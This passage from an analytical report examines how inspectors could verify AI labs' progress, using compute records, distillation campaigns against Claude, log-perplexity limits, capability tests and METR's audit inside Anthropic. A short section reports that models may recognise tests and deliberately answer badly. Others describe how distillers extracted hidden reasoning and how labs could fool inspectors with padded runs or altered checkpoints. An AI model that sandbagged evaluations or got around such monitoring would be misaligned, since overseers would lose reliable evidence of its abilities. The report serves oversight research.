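loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*_t | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_{t−1}),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the prompt and the earlier tokens. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Nobody at either lab has to put the skill into words. It is a little like Collins's physicists learning from a working group, except that the student can study millions of examples.

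The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers during reinforcement learning, or generate new problems for the student to train on.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

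| Lab | Exchanges | What the lab was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for use in reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use with little supervision |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produces training data for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The labs often got their accounts from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers.

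These are a company's allegations against its competitors, and Anthropic used them to argue for chip export controls that it already supported. Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from account data and, in some cases, from what other companies had seen. Distillation itself is a standard technique, which Anthropic says labs routinely use on their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long-running argument about how to distinguish fraud from standard industry practice. For a verifier, whether the labs broke the law matters less than the fact that a lab can gain capability this way.

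The campaigns seem to have grown since then. ChinaTalk reports that an Alibaba campaign disclosed in September involved 151 million exchanges and concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect extraction. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

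Those figures also come from the companies. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards, and researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers who ask a model to edit files and run tests have to see those actions. A competitor can train on those actions, check the code by running it, and continue with its own reinforcement learning.

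### What the receiving lab's compute record shows

A rough calculation shows how little compute the copying itself can take. Suppose the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 useful tokens each, or 32 billion in total. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight that the model uses. A student that uses 40 billion weights per token would therefore need

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 8 × 10^21 FLOP

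to train on all of them once. That is about five hours of work for 1,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed. If the answers were ten times as long, it would still take only a little over two days.

The record omits the compute Anthropic used to produce the answers and the compute used to develop the teacher, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and failed experiments. An inspector who saw only the student's total compute might conclude that the lab had found a remarkably efficient method.

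A lab that distills another lab's model still needs chips. It has to pretrain a student good enough to benefit, and reinforcement learning on borrowed problems can use a lot of its own compute. Anthropic argues that distilling on this scale requires advanced chips. But the lab's compute record understates its gain, because it includes only the compute used to learn from the teacher, not what the other lab used to develop the capabilities being copied.

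Inspectors with deeper access could find the copied answers in a training transcript of the kind that Shavit and others propose, although the lab could rewrite the answers or claim that its own model had produced them. The lab whose model supplied the answers may have better evidence. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers from details of their requests, none of which would appear in the logs of DeepSeek's chips. Inspectors would miss this evidence under an agreement that relied only on inspecting the receiving lab.

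### Other ways know-how arrives

Distillation is only one way to benefit from following the leader. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. A lab a few months behind can buy datasets and training exercises for less than the leader paid, or adopt methods that the leader has already shown to work. It can also hire people, read papers or steal secrets, each of which leaves a different trace:

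| Source | What the lab gains | What its compute record would show |
|---|---|---|
| Published work | Methods, and proof that something is possible | Small tests of the method |
| New staff | Skill, and memories of what failed elsewhere | Nothing until they run something |
| Leaked or stolen documents | Secret methods, often with steps missing | Tests that look like the lab's own research |
| Stolen weights | A finished model | The model running, with no training run behind it |
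| Second-hand datasets and exercises | The results of another lab's preparation | Training, but not the work of preparing the data |

Some imported knowledge even reduces the compute a lab uses. For example, a new employee might tell colleagues that a promising idea fails in large models. If the lab had planned to test that idea on 100 H100s for a month, it can skip the test and use about 72,000 fewer chip-hours. Its research has advanced, but its logs show less activity than they would have otherwise.

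Just knowing that something works can be valuable. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how Britain's 1952 nuclear test encouraged the French programme by suggesting that a bomb was easier to develop than people had assumed. A lab that sees a competitor's new model learns something similar, even if the competitor publishes nothing about the method.

### How far behind Chinese labs would be on their own

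The gap between American and Chinese labs gives some idea of how much a lab gains by following others. ChinaTalk combines two pieces of research to estimate that Chinese labs would trail American ones by 13 to 14 months on their own, instead of 6 to 7.

The observed gap comes mainly from Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average. The larger figure draws on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP starts from the 16-fold American advantage in compute, which holds even counting chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. It uses the historical relationship between compute and capability to calculate that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model, that distillation lets Chinese labs recover about 6.5 months of that lead. The remaining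 6.5 months is close to the gap Epoch observed.

A simplified version of the calculation shows what the 13 months depends on. If the leader's effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, a lab with a sixteenth of the compute and equally good methods is behind by

12 × ln(16) / ln(*g*) months.

The lag is about 14 months at 10-fold a year, close to IFP's figure, and would be about 10 months at 30-fold. The estimate is therefore uncertain because algorithmic efficiency is uncertain. It also assumes that the two countries' labs have equally good methods of their own.

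That last assumption is disputed. Chinese labs have made important efficiency gains, and if they generally get more from each chip, copying would explain less of their progress. ChinaTalk doubts that they do, citing an argument by Epoch's Anson Ho that labs with little compute have no obvious advantage in finding better methods. Labs with more compute can run more experiments, and discoveries spread both ways between them and labs with less.

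American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release quickly, so ChinaTalk's writer would add about two months to the American lead, bringing the observed gap to about nine months. If IFP's 13 months is right, copying would account for only about four of those months. If distillation does save Chinese labs 6.5 months, they would be more than 15 months behind without it. The evidence isn't enough to tell which of these is closer, and ChinaTalk notes that other estimates vary considerably.

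If the estimate is right, someone who judged Chinese labs only by an accurate count of their chips would think they were about half a year further behind than they are. The new safeguards against distillation will partly test the estimate. If the safeguards work as well as Anthropic and OpenAI claim, and distillation matters as much as IFP estimates, the gap should widen. If it stays near seven months, Chinese labs may have found other ways to keep pace, or they may have depended on distillation less than IFP thought.

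## Measuring the model instead: prediction loss and capability tests

Copied answers, new staff and stolen documents leave little trace in a lab's compute records, but they should eventually affect its models. If a lab has learned something useful, its next model will be better than expected from its compute alone. Inspectors could therefore measure the model, work out how much of the improvement the compute explains, and treat the rest as evidence of know-how. They can in principle verify the compute of declared chips, and they can measure the model by checking how well it predicts text or testing what it can do.

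### OpenAI's proposal for a shared measure

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI companies should compare their models by log-perplexity. This is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it hasn't seen. For a text of *N* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*_N, it is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*y*_t | *y*₁, …, *y*_{t−1}),

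where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower *L* means better predictions. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, e^(−*L*) is the (geometric) average of those probabilities.

The essay gives scores for OpenAI's base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test data are a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training.

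| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities that nobody can yet name |

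Pachocki thinks prediction loss will outlast today's benchmarks. Most modern tests would be pointless for GPT-2, and GPT-4 had little room left to improve on the tests of GPT-2's day, but every base model predicts text. He doesn't claim that anyone could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He worries that AI research could see the same sudden progress as mathematics, perhaps as soon as 2027, and that methods for monitoring AI would not keep up.

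He therefore proposes common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS notes that he set no first limit and no date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he also left open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it.

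Even so, a limit on log-perplexity would stay equally strict as methods improve, whereas a compute cap loosens. Better methods would help a lab reach the limit sooner and more cheaply, but it would still have to stop there. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, who made a similar point in a personal capacity. The staff member wasn't sure log-perplexity was the right measure for pacing, but preferred it to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

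Measuring prediction loss would take little compute. Running a model on text takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each weight it uses. If a model uses 80 billion weights per token, scoring ten million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP. That is a little over an hour's work for one H100 at 40% of its top speed, although several chips would be needed to hold the model. A verifier could run the test inside a trusted cluster that keeps the test text hidden from the lab and the weights hidden from the verifier.

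But a lab near the limit would have a reason to score badly. It could hand over an earlier checkpoint or slightly damage the weights. The verifier would need to confirm from the training records that it had received the right model.

### Comparing one lab with another

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has already reported a score on OpenAI's data. Mowshowitz quotes him as giving 0.819 for a model called MAI-2 Base and placing it close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the two companies' scores are directly comparable, but few other pairs of labs could make such a comparison.

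Different tokenizers can make equally good models look different. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of code, and each has a total error of 240. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity, or average error per token, is 240/250 = 0.96. If the second model's tokenizer splits it into 300 tokens, its log-perplexity is 240/300 = 0.80. The second model appears much better, though both predicted the passage equally well.

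Suleyman suggests that labs could report bits per byte instead, which divides the total error by the length of the text:

bits per byte = (*L* × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2).

Both models then score about 0.35.

The problem may also affect OpenAI's own series. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published scores don't correct for the change. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually makes fewer, longer tokens, and each one is harder to predict. If OpenAI made no correction, its newer models are better relative to GPT-4 than their scores indicate.

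Bits per byte doesn't settle which text to use. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) shows how much this matters. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, compared its training recipe with those behind several models whose weights are public. For each kind of text, it estimated how much compute its recipe would need to match a rival's score, and divided the rival's actual compute by that amount. These were the results against the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro:

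| Test text | Magic's estimated advantage in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 21-fold |
| Private code | 48-fold |
| Computer science papers | 120-fold |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127-fold |

Magic is making these claims about its own product, and it chose texts that suit its aims. But the same two recipes produced all four figures, which differ by a factor of six, so a lab's measured efficiency gain depends on what the verifier asks its model to predict. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports that Microsoft also claims a range for its new base model, 4 to 12 times the pretraining efficiency of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

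Labs would also have to agree to publish. Anthropic, which tracks its models with an internal capability index, has said it prefers capability tests. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to release its log-perplexity scores anyway, even if outsiders can compare them only with those of its earlier models. But he thinks securities law may prevent this before 14 December, when the quiet period after Anthropic's IPO ends.

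### What pretraining loss leaves out

OpenAI's own series contains the best evidence against relying on log-perplexity alone. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing similar scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and can do far more. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible, because OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. The change of tokenizer could also explain part of the flat stretch.

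Epoch AI's capability index, a separate measure that combines many benchmarks, suggests real progress during the flat stretch. OpenAI's scores rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Models without reasoning training gained only about 6 points a year.

Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases what it can do but doesn't lower its log-perplexity. If labs agreed only to a limit on log-perplexity, they could stop improving pretraining and move their best researchers to post-training. OpenAI's graph shows roughly this pattern for 2023 to 2025.

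Prediction loss and capability tests can rank models in opposite orders. Magic found that the base model of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra predicted worked mathematics better than DeepSeek V4 Pro's, with a loss of 0.619 bits per byte against 0.678. But on Magic's private test of competition problems, the finished Nemotron model solved 27% and the finished DeepSeek model solved 65%. Magic suspects that Nvidia's post-training was weaker.

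Among models trained with the same recipe, though, lower loss went with greater ability. Magic used its latest recipe to train models of four sizes, then put the two largest through short runs of reinforcement learning. Before those runs, the larger of the two had a loss of 0.587 on the worked mathematics and the smaller 0.647. Afterwards, the larger solved 72% of the competition problems and the smaller 31%. Magic scaled reinforcement learning with pretraining, so the larger model also got more of it, and the difference in loss may not explain the whole gap in problems solved.

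Pretraining loss seems to predict fairly well what a lab's next finished model could do if post-training stays about the same, but it predicts this poorly when post-training changes. It is also a mistake to treat a particular score as the cause of a particular ability. Mowshowitz says of the progress in mathematics that many things were improving at once.

### Working out the residual

A verifier who knows both a model's loss and its compute can estimate how much the lab's methods have improved. The calculation assumes that loss follows a scaling law,

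*L* = *E* + *k* × *C*^(−*a*),

where *C* is effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), *a* describes how quickly loss falls as *C* grows, and *k* is a constant. *E* is the floor, the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a programmer will type next. For two models with losses *L*₁ and *L*₂, the constant *k* cancels out:

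*C*₂/*C*₁ = ((*L*₁ − *E*)/(*L*₂ − *E*))^(1/*a*).

GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code was 0.91, and the loss of the model that began solving open mathematics problems was 0.76. OpenAI hasn't published the exponent *a* or the floor *E* for its code, so any values are illustrative. If *E* is 0.5, GPT-4 was 0.41 above the floor and the later model was 0.26 above it, a ratio of 1.58. If *a* is 0.1, effective compute grew by this ratio to the tenth power, or 95-fold. If inspectors have verified that physical compute for pretraining grew 10-fold, better methods and data must account for the remaining factor of 9.5.

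Other values of *a* and *E* lead to very different conclusions:

| Floor (*E*) | Growth in effective compute if *a* = 0.1 | Efficiency gain if *a* = 0.1 | Growth in effective compute if *a* = 0.2 | Efficiency gain if *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17-fold | 1.7-fold | 4.1-fold | 0.4-fold |
| 0.5 | 95-fold | 9.5-fold | 9.8-fold | About 1 (no gain) |
| 0.6 | 745-fold | 75-fold | 27-fold | 2.7-fold |

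The same two scores and verified chips could mean that the lab's methods became 75 times as efficient or that they got worse. A leading lab's methods are unlikely to have got worse, so a verifier would reject the values of *a* and *E* that imply this, but a wide range would remain.

Small errors in the scores matter too. If GPT-4 would have scored 0.95 with the newer tokenizer, the 95-fold growth becomes about 240-fold.

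The floor matters more as models approach it. If OpenAI is right that models will soon score 0.68, the floor must be below that, but it could be only slightly below. At *E* = 0.67, the growth in the example would be about 18,000-fold. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of his measure, and he expects small improvements in loss near the floor to come with larger gains in ability.

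The values are hard to determine from real training runs. Magic reports the loss of its recipe on private code at four sizes, each with roughly ten times the compute of the one before. If the smallest run used 10^21 FLOP, a curve through the three smallest runs has a floor of about 0.14 bits per byte and an *a* of about 0.11, while a curve through the three largest has a floor of about 0.19 and an *a* of about 0.31. These values apply only to Magic's recipe and test text, but they show how much a single run can change the fit.

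Comparing recipes is safer within the range that a lab has tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.202 on the private code after about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Magic's fitted curve reaches that score at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which gives the 48-fold figure. Magic had trained both smaller and larger models, so it didn't need to know the floor.

A verifier could ask a lab to do the same each year by training a few small models with the old recipe and a few with the new one. The test would work only if the lab used its real recipe. It would also understate the gains from methods that mainly help large models, as the Transformer did in Gundlach's experiments.

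Magic's history also shows why a verifier would want the residual. Its main training run used 3.85 × 10^24 FLOP in early 2026, 1.91 × 10^24 in July, and 1.63 × 10^24 in September. Magic estimates that its recipe became 11 times as efficient between the first and second runs, and another 24 times as efficient between the second and third. A verifier who looked only at the size of the runs would have thought the company was in decline. The earliest versions had serious faults to fix, so a leading lab could hardly improve at that rate.

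Public information about leading labs usually lacks either the loss or the compute. OpenAI published losses without the compute used. It attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, but doesn't say how much came from research versus compute. For Microsoft, both numbers are available. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that pretraining MAI-Base-2, apparently the model that scored 0.819, took 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips 38 days. That is about 14.6 million chip-hours. If Microsoft publishes the same two numbers for its next model, outsiders could attempt the calculation.

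### What a pass proves and a failure doesn't

Capability tests avoid some of these difficulties because they directly measure something people care about. If a model breaks into a realistic test network without help, and testers have made sure that it hadn't seen the solution in training, they can conclude without any theory about loss or compute that it can break into such a network.

A failure proves much less. The testers may have written a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or given the model too little time to think. They may also have tried too few times. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 0.3% of attempts. In 100 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is

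1 − 0.997^100 ≈ 26%,

so testers would probably report that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding.

More attempts at testing a model solve only part of the problem, because further training can bring out abilities that no prompt would have revealed. OpenAI apparently made o1 by training GPT-4o further. Even a verifier who had tested GPT-4o patiently would not have found o1's skill at competition mathematics.

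Testers can train the model further before they test it. Even then, nobody can currently establish an upper bound on what an AI system can do, according to Scher, who cites a 2024 paper by Barnett and Thiergart on the limits of AI evaluations. Inspectors can therefore prove that a lab has violated an agreement forbidding a capability, but not that it has complied.

### Models that recognise a test, and models left out of it

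A model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently, for example by avoiding a dangerous action or answering badly on purpose. Testers have usually assumed that a model tries as hard in a test as it would elsewhere. Scher writes that researchers lack methods that remain reliable as models become more aware of tests, citing 2026 reports by Anthropic (on its model Claude Mythos Preview) and Meta. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase further as log-perplexity falls, and expects today's main methods of auditing a model's behaviour to become less reliable.

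If a model knows it is being tested, a verifier can no longer assume that a poor result shows the model's real ability. The model isn't necessarily hiding anything, and knowing about the test may have no effect on a coding exercise.

Prediction loss is probably harder for a model to fake. The verifier reads the probabilities that a base model gives to existing text, and the model was pretrained only to make those probabilities accurate. Magic prefers loss because base models are so sensitive to the wording of a prompt that tests which ask them to write answers give unreliable results.

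Neither measurement works on a model that the lab withholds. The lab might instead submit last year's model, or a version with some skills trained out. Scher points out that inspectors need access to any model they evaluate, so testing can't work when development is entirely secret. Cooperative labs could still give inspectors access before release.

Compute monitoring helps inspectors test models beyond those a lab chooses to submit. If the lab's records show a 90-day run on 20,000 chips, inspectors can ask for the weights from that run, check them against hashes from the chips, and test the model. This covers only declared chips, and a lab could still do some post-training elsewhere.

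### Unexplained gains as an alarm

Even imperfect tests can show that something has changed. Scher applies this idea to an international halt on AI development, which would restrict compute and research. If all parties complied, their models' capabilities shouldn't rise. A rise would suggest that someone had obtained more compute, better methods or better data, although the test wouldn't show which.

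Under an agreement that permits some progress, inspectors would first have to predict how much to expect. Suppose they have measured a lab's model at 0.80 on a fixed text. Three months later, the lab declares a new model trained with the same physical compute. At the wide range of growth rates considered earlier, efficiency should have grown 1.2-fold to 2.7-fold in that time. The inspectors then measure the new model at 0.74. With *a* at 0.1, the comparison looks like this:

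| Floor (*E*) | Expected loss | Growth in efficiency that 0.74 implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 to 0.79 | 3.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.77 to 0.79 | 9.3-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.78 to 0.80 | 35-fold |

The inspectors can't say how much the lab's methods improved, but the improvement exceeds the expected range in every row, so they have good reason to ask about it. The unknown floor affects that conclusion less than it affects the estimate, but the conclusion does depend on *a*. If *a* were 0.2 and the floor 0.3, a score of 0.74 would imply only a 1.9-fold gain, which is within the expected range. The inspectors would therefore need loss figures from several of the lab's earlier runs to set a sensible threshold for questioning a gain.

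An alarm can have innocent causes. The lab may have bought better data or adopted a published method, or, in capability tests, the testers may have learned to write better prompts. Some abilities also appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, as OpenAI observed with open mathematics problems, so a jump in a test score doesn't prove a jump in methods. Scher notes that researchers still can't reliably predict how extra compute or better methods will affect particular abilities, and concludes that test results can justify further investigation but can't settle whether a lab broke the rules. Inspectors would next want to see the training data, the code and the records of undeclared changes, and to talk to the people who built the model.

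The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of compliance. A lab that has found a much better method could use it to train a smaller model that looks ordinary. Inspectors who know how much compute the lab used will notice that the model is too good for its size, but they may miss this if the lab pads the run with wasted operations.

### Methods that no model contains yet

Even if all these problems were solved and a verifier could measure exactly what every model can do, including after any further training, it could miss better methods that a lab has developed but not yet used. Two labs might have models with identical results, while only one of them has finished testing a recipe that would triple its efficiency. Measuring the models can't distinguish the two labs, because neither model was trained with the new recipe.

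Even a delay of a few weeks can matter. If inspectors had tested Magic's July model in August 2026, they would have found no sign of the 24-fold gain that the company claimed for its September model, though its researchers had presumably found some of the improvements behind it by then. Magic says its gains came from tens of separate changes, and it tests each one by training three models, the largest with about a hundred times the compute of the smallest. Every few weeks, it also trains a model at a tenth of full size. If inspectors measured those smaller models too, they would learn of improvements earlier, but the lab would have to give them access to its experiments as well as its finished models.

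Inspectors might learn something about what a lab could discover next by testing its model's skill at AI research. If the model does well, the lab can probably produce new methods faster than its staff could alone. But the test wouldn't show which methods the lab has already produced. During a pause in training, the lab could have the model propose thousands of improvements and save them for later, and inspectors who retested the model would get the same results as before.

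## Auditing a lab from inside: compute records and the METR investigation of Anthropic

To find methods that a lab has developed but not yet used in a finished model, inspectors would have to examine its research by reading internal records and talking to staff. Two publications from November 2026 show how this might work. Dean and Larsen proposed a way to audit how a company divides its chips between research and other uses. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported on the eleven weeks it spent inside Anthropic trying to find out how fast the company was improving its models and why.

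### A ledger of chip-hours

Dean and Larsen want each AI company to keep a database of every job on its chips, measured in chip-hours. For a research job, the entry would give the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, the code and the datasets. For a job that runs a finished model, it would give the account that made the request, the model, the number of tokens and the full text, unless the company has promised not to keep the text. Entries would also link to each other, so an auditor could trace an experiment back to the AI agent that launched it.

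The company then converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, because an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. The conversion rate can change the result considerably. Suppose a company does its research on 2,000 new chips and serves customers on 8,000 old ones. Research takes 33% of the compute if a new chip counts as two old ones, and 50% if it counts as four. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the rates they use.

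Next, people and AI systems sort the jobs by whether they contribute to more capable models. About every two weeks, the company publishes the share of compute that went to each category, with an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor checks the figures. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company moves most of its research compute to other uses:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
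| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company also trains on | 2% | About 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together fall from 66% to 20%, a 3.3-fold reduction. Most of the compute goes to customers, which a company would presumably accept more readily than switching chips off. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly building better successors) by a year. They don't think a year is enough to make AI safe, and would use it to put more durable rules in place.

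They also doubt that their basic method could verify a slowdown, since companies would then have a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even if companies had that incentive. The 6% figure is a projection for a proposed system, not an error rate from a real audit. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

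If 6% means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 20% might be using 26% for capabilities. Its cut would then be 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold. An audit with that error could still confirm a large cut. But at a lab with 20,000 H100s, six points is 1,200 chips, which could run more than 1,200 experiments a month at 10^21 FLOP each. Half of the innovations that Barnett studied took no more compute than one such experiment.

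### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

An auditor can check a chip-hour against the machine that ran it, but whether the job was capabilities research is partly a matter of opinion. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also makes models safer. They concede that the term is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases.

A safety team could train a model to spot mistakes in code written by another model, and the company could then use it to grade answers during reinforcement learning to train a model that codes better. Tests for dangerous skills can also show which of two training recipes works better. Dean and Larsen think the exact boundary between safety and capabilities work matters less than preventing a company from making large capability gains with work it has labelled as something else. Preventing this requires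 someone to judge what the work could be used for, as well as what the team intended.

A broad definition covers more of these cases but gives companies more to dispute. Under a 15% cap, every safety project an auditor reclassifies leaves the company less compute for research. Teams could mislabel some projects without intending to deceive, as they learn which descriptions keep their work outside the cap.

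Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish descriptions of a random sample of non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30 each time, with projects that use more compute more likely to be chosen. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute attributed to non-capabilities work, a sample would include at least one about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If they used 1%, the chance would be 26%. A project that continued for a year would almost certainly appear in one of the samples, but readers would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the company's description.

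Misreporting should also carry a penalty. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, and later move them into financial statements or another channel with real liability. A chief executive who could be liable for a false figure would have a reason to check it. Liability wouldn't help against deception by executives, or against staff who hid work from them.

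### Effort and learning

Even a perfect ledger would show how a lab used its compute but not what it learned. One sample entry in the proposal describes a training job that used a particular script and web dataset and took 96,000 chip-hours. The entry would be the same whether the run failed or revealed a training recipe twice as efficient as the old one.

An auditor can't even measure research effort from a share of compute without knowing the total. If a company cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its compute while its stock of chips grows 3.3-fold, it uses as much compute for that research as before. Better methods have a similar effect. A lab that triples its efficiency can train about three times as many experimental models of a given quality on the same chips.

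The estimate that a 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year also depends heavily on how well researchers can make up for lost compute, which nobody has settled.

Limiting research compute still has an advantage over limiting only training runs. Lifland warns that a lab that can keep experimenting while it waits for permission to train will accumulate a "software overhang" of unused methods. A rival could steal the methods in the meantime, or the lab could make several years' worth of ordinary gains in one step when training resumes. A cap on research compute should slow the accumulation, but an auditor who has only the compute records can't tell how large the overhang already is.

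### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR tried to measure what Anthropic's research was achieving. Its staff worked at the lab from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

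thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reprints METR's summary of what it could see. The list includes:

- scores for Anthropic's internal models, with samples of the test tasks;
- the compute used in various kinds of training;
- the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning over time;
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances;
- staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents;
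- about 15 interviews with key employees.

Two Anthropic researchers also met often with the team, collected data and helped with the analysis. METR called the access unprecedented. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews.

The efficiency figures are probably the most valuable item for a verifier interested in know-how, because they bear directly on how much Anthropic's methods have improved. Outsiders have to guess this from the few models whose training compute they know. The public summary doesn't mention access to training code or recipes. Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and, in a few cases, withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

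METR relied on Anthropic's own records, so its investigation is not evidence about chips or experiments that a lab keeps out of its records. Anthropic had invited METR in and had little obvious reason to hide a cluster, but a lab breaking an agreement would have a reason to hide one.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Such an index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to put models and tests on one scale. In a common form, the expected score of a model on a test is

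1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model with *C* equal to *D* would score 50%. No model has to take every test, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if no single test suits both.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, says Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few models and tests link the internal scores to Epoch's public ones, so outsiders can't compare the two directly. To detect acceleration, the method fits one straight line to earlier scores and another to later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

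The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That is about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

That interval doesn't cover every way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its choices. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

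Anthropic's technical report for its model Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it included newer models that the company hadn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic had finished training three such models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. thezvi argues that with only the released models, one could still claim that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models make that claim hard to defend. An inspector who tested only the released models would have had much weaker evidence of acceleration.

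METR's overall conclusion is less precise than the index suggests. METR judged that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have been surprising. This judgement draws on the index, the interviews and other internal evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes it to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

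METR adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it could exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster. The direction of change seems reasonably well supported, but its size is quite uncertain.

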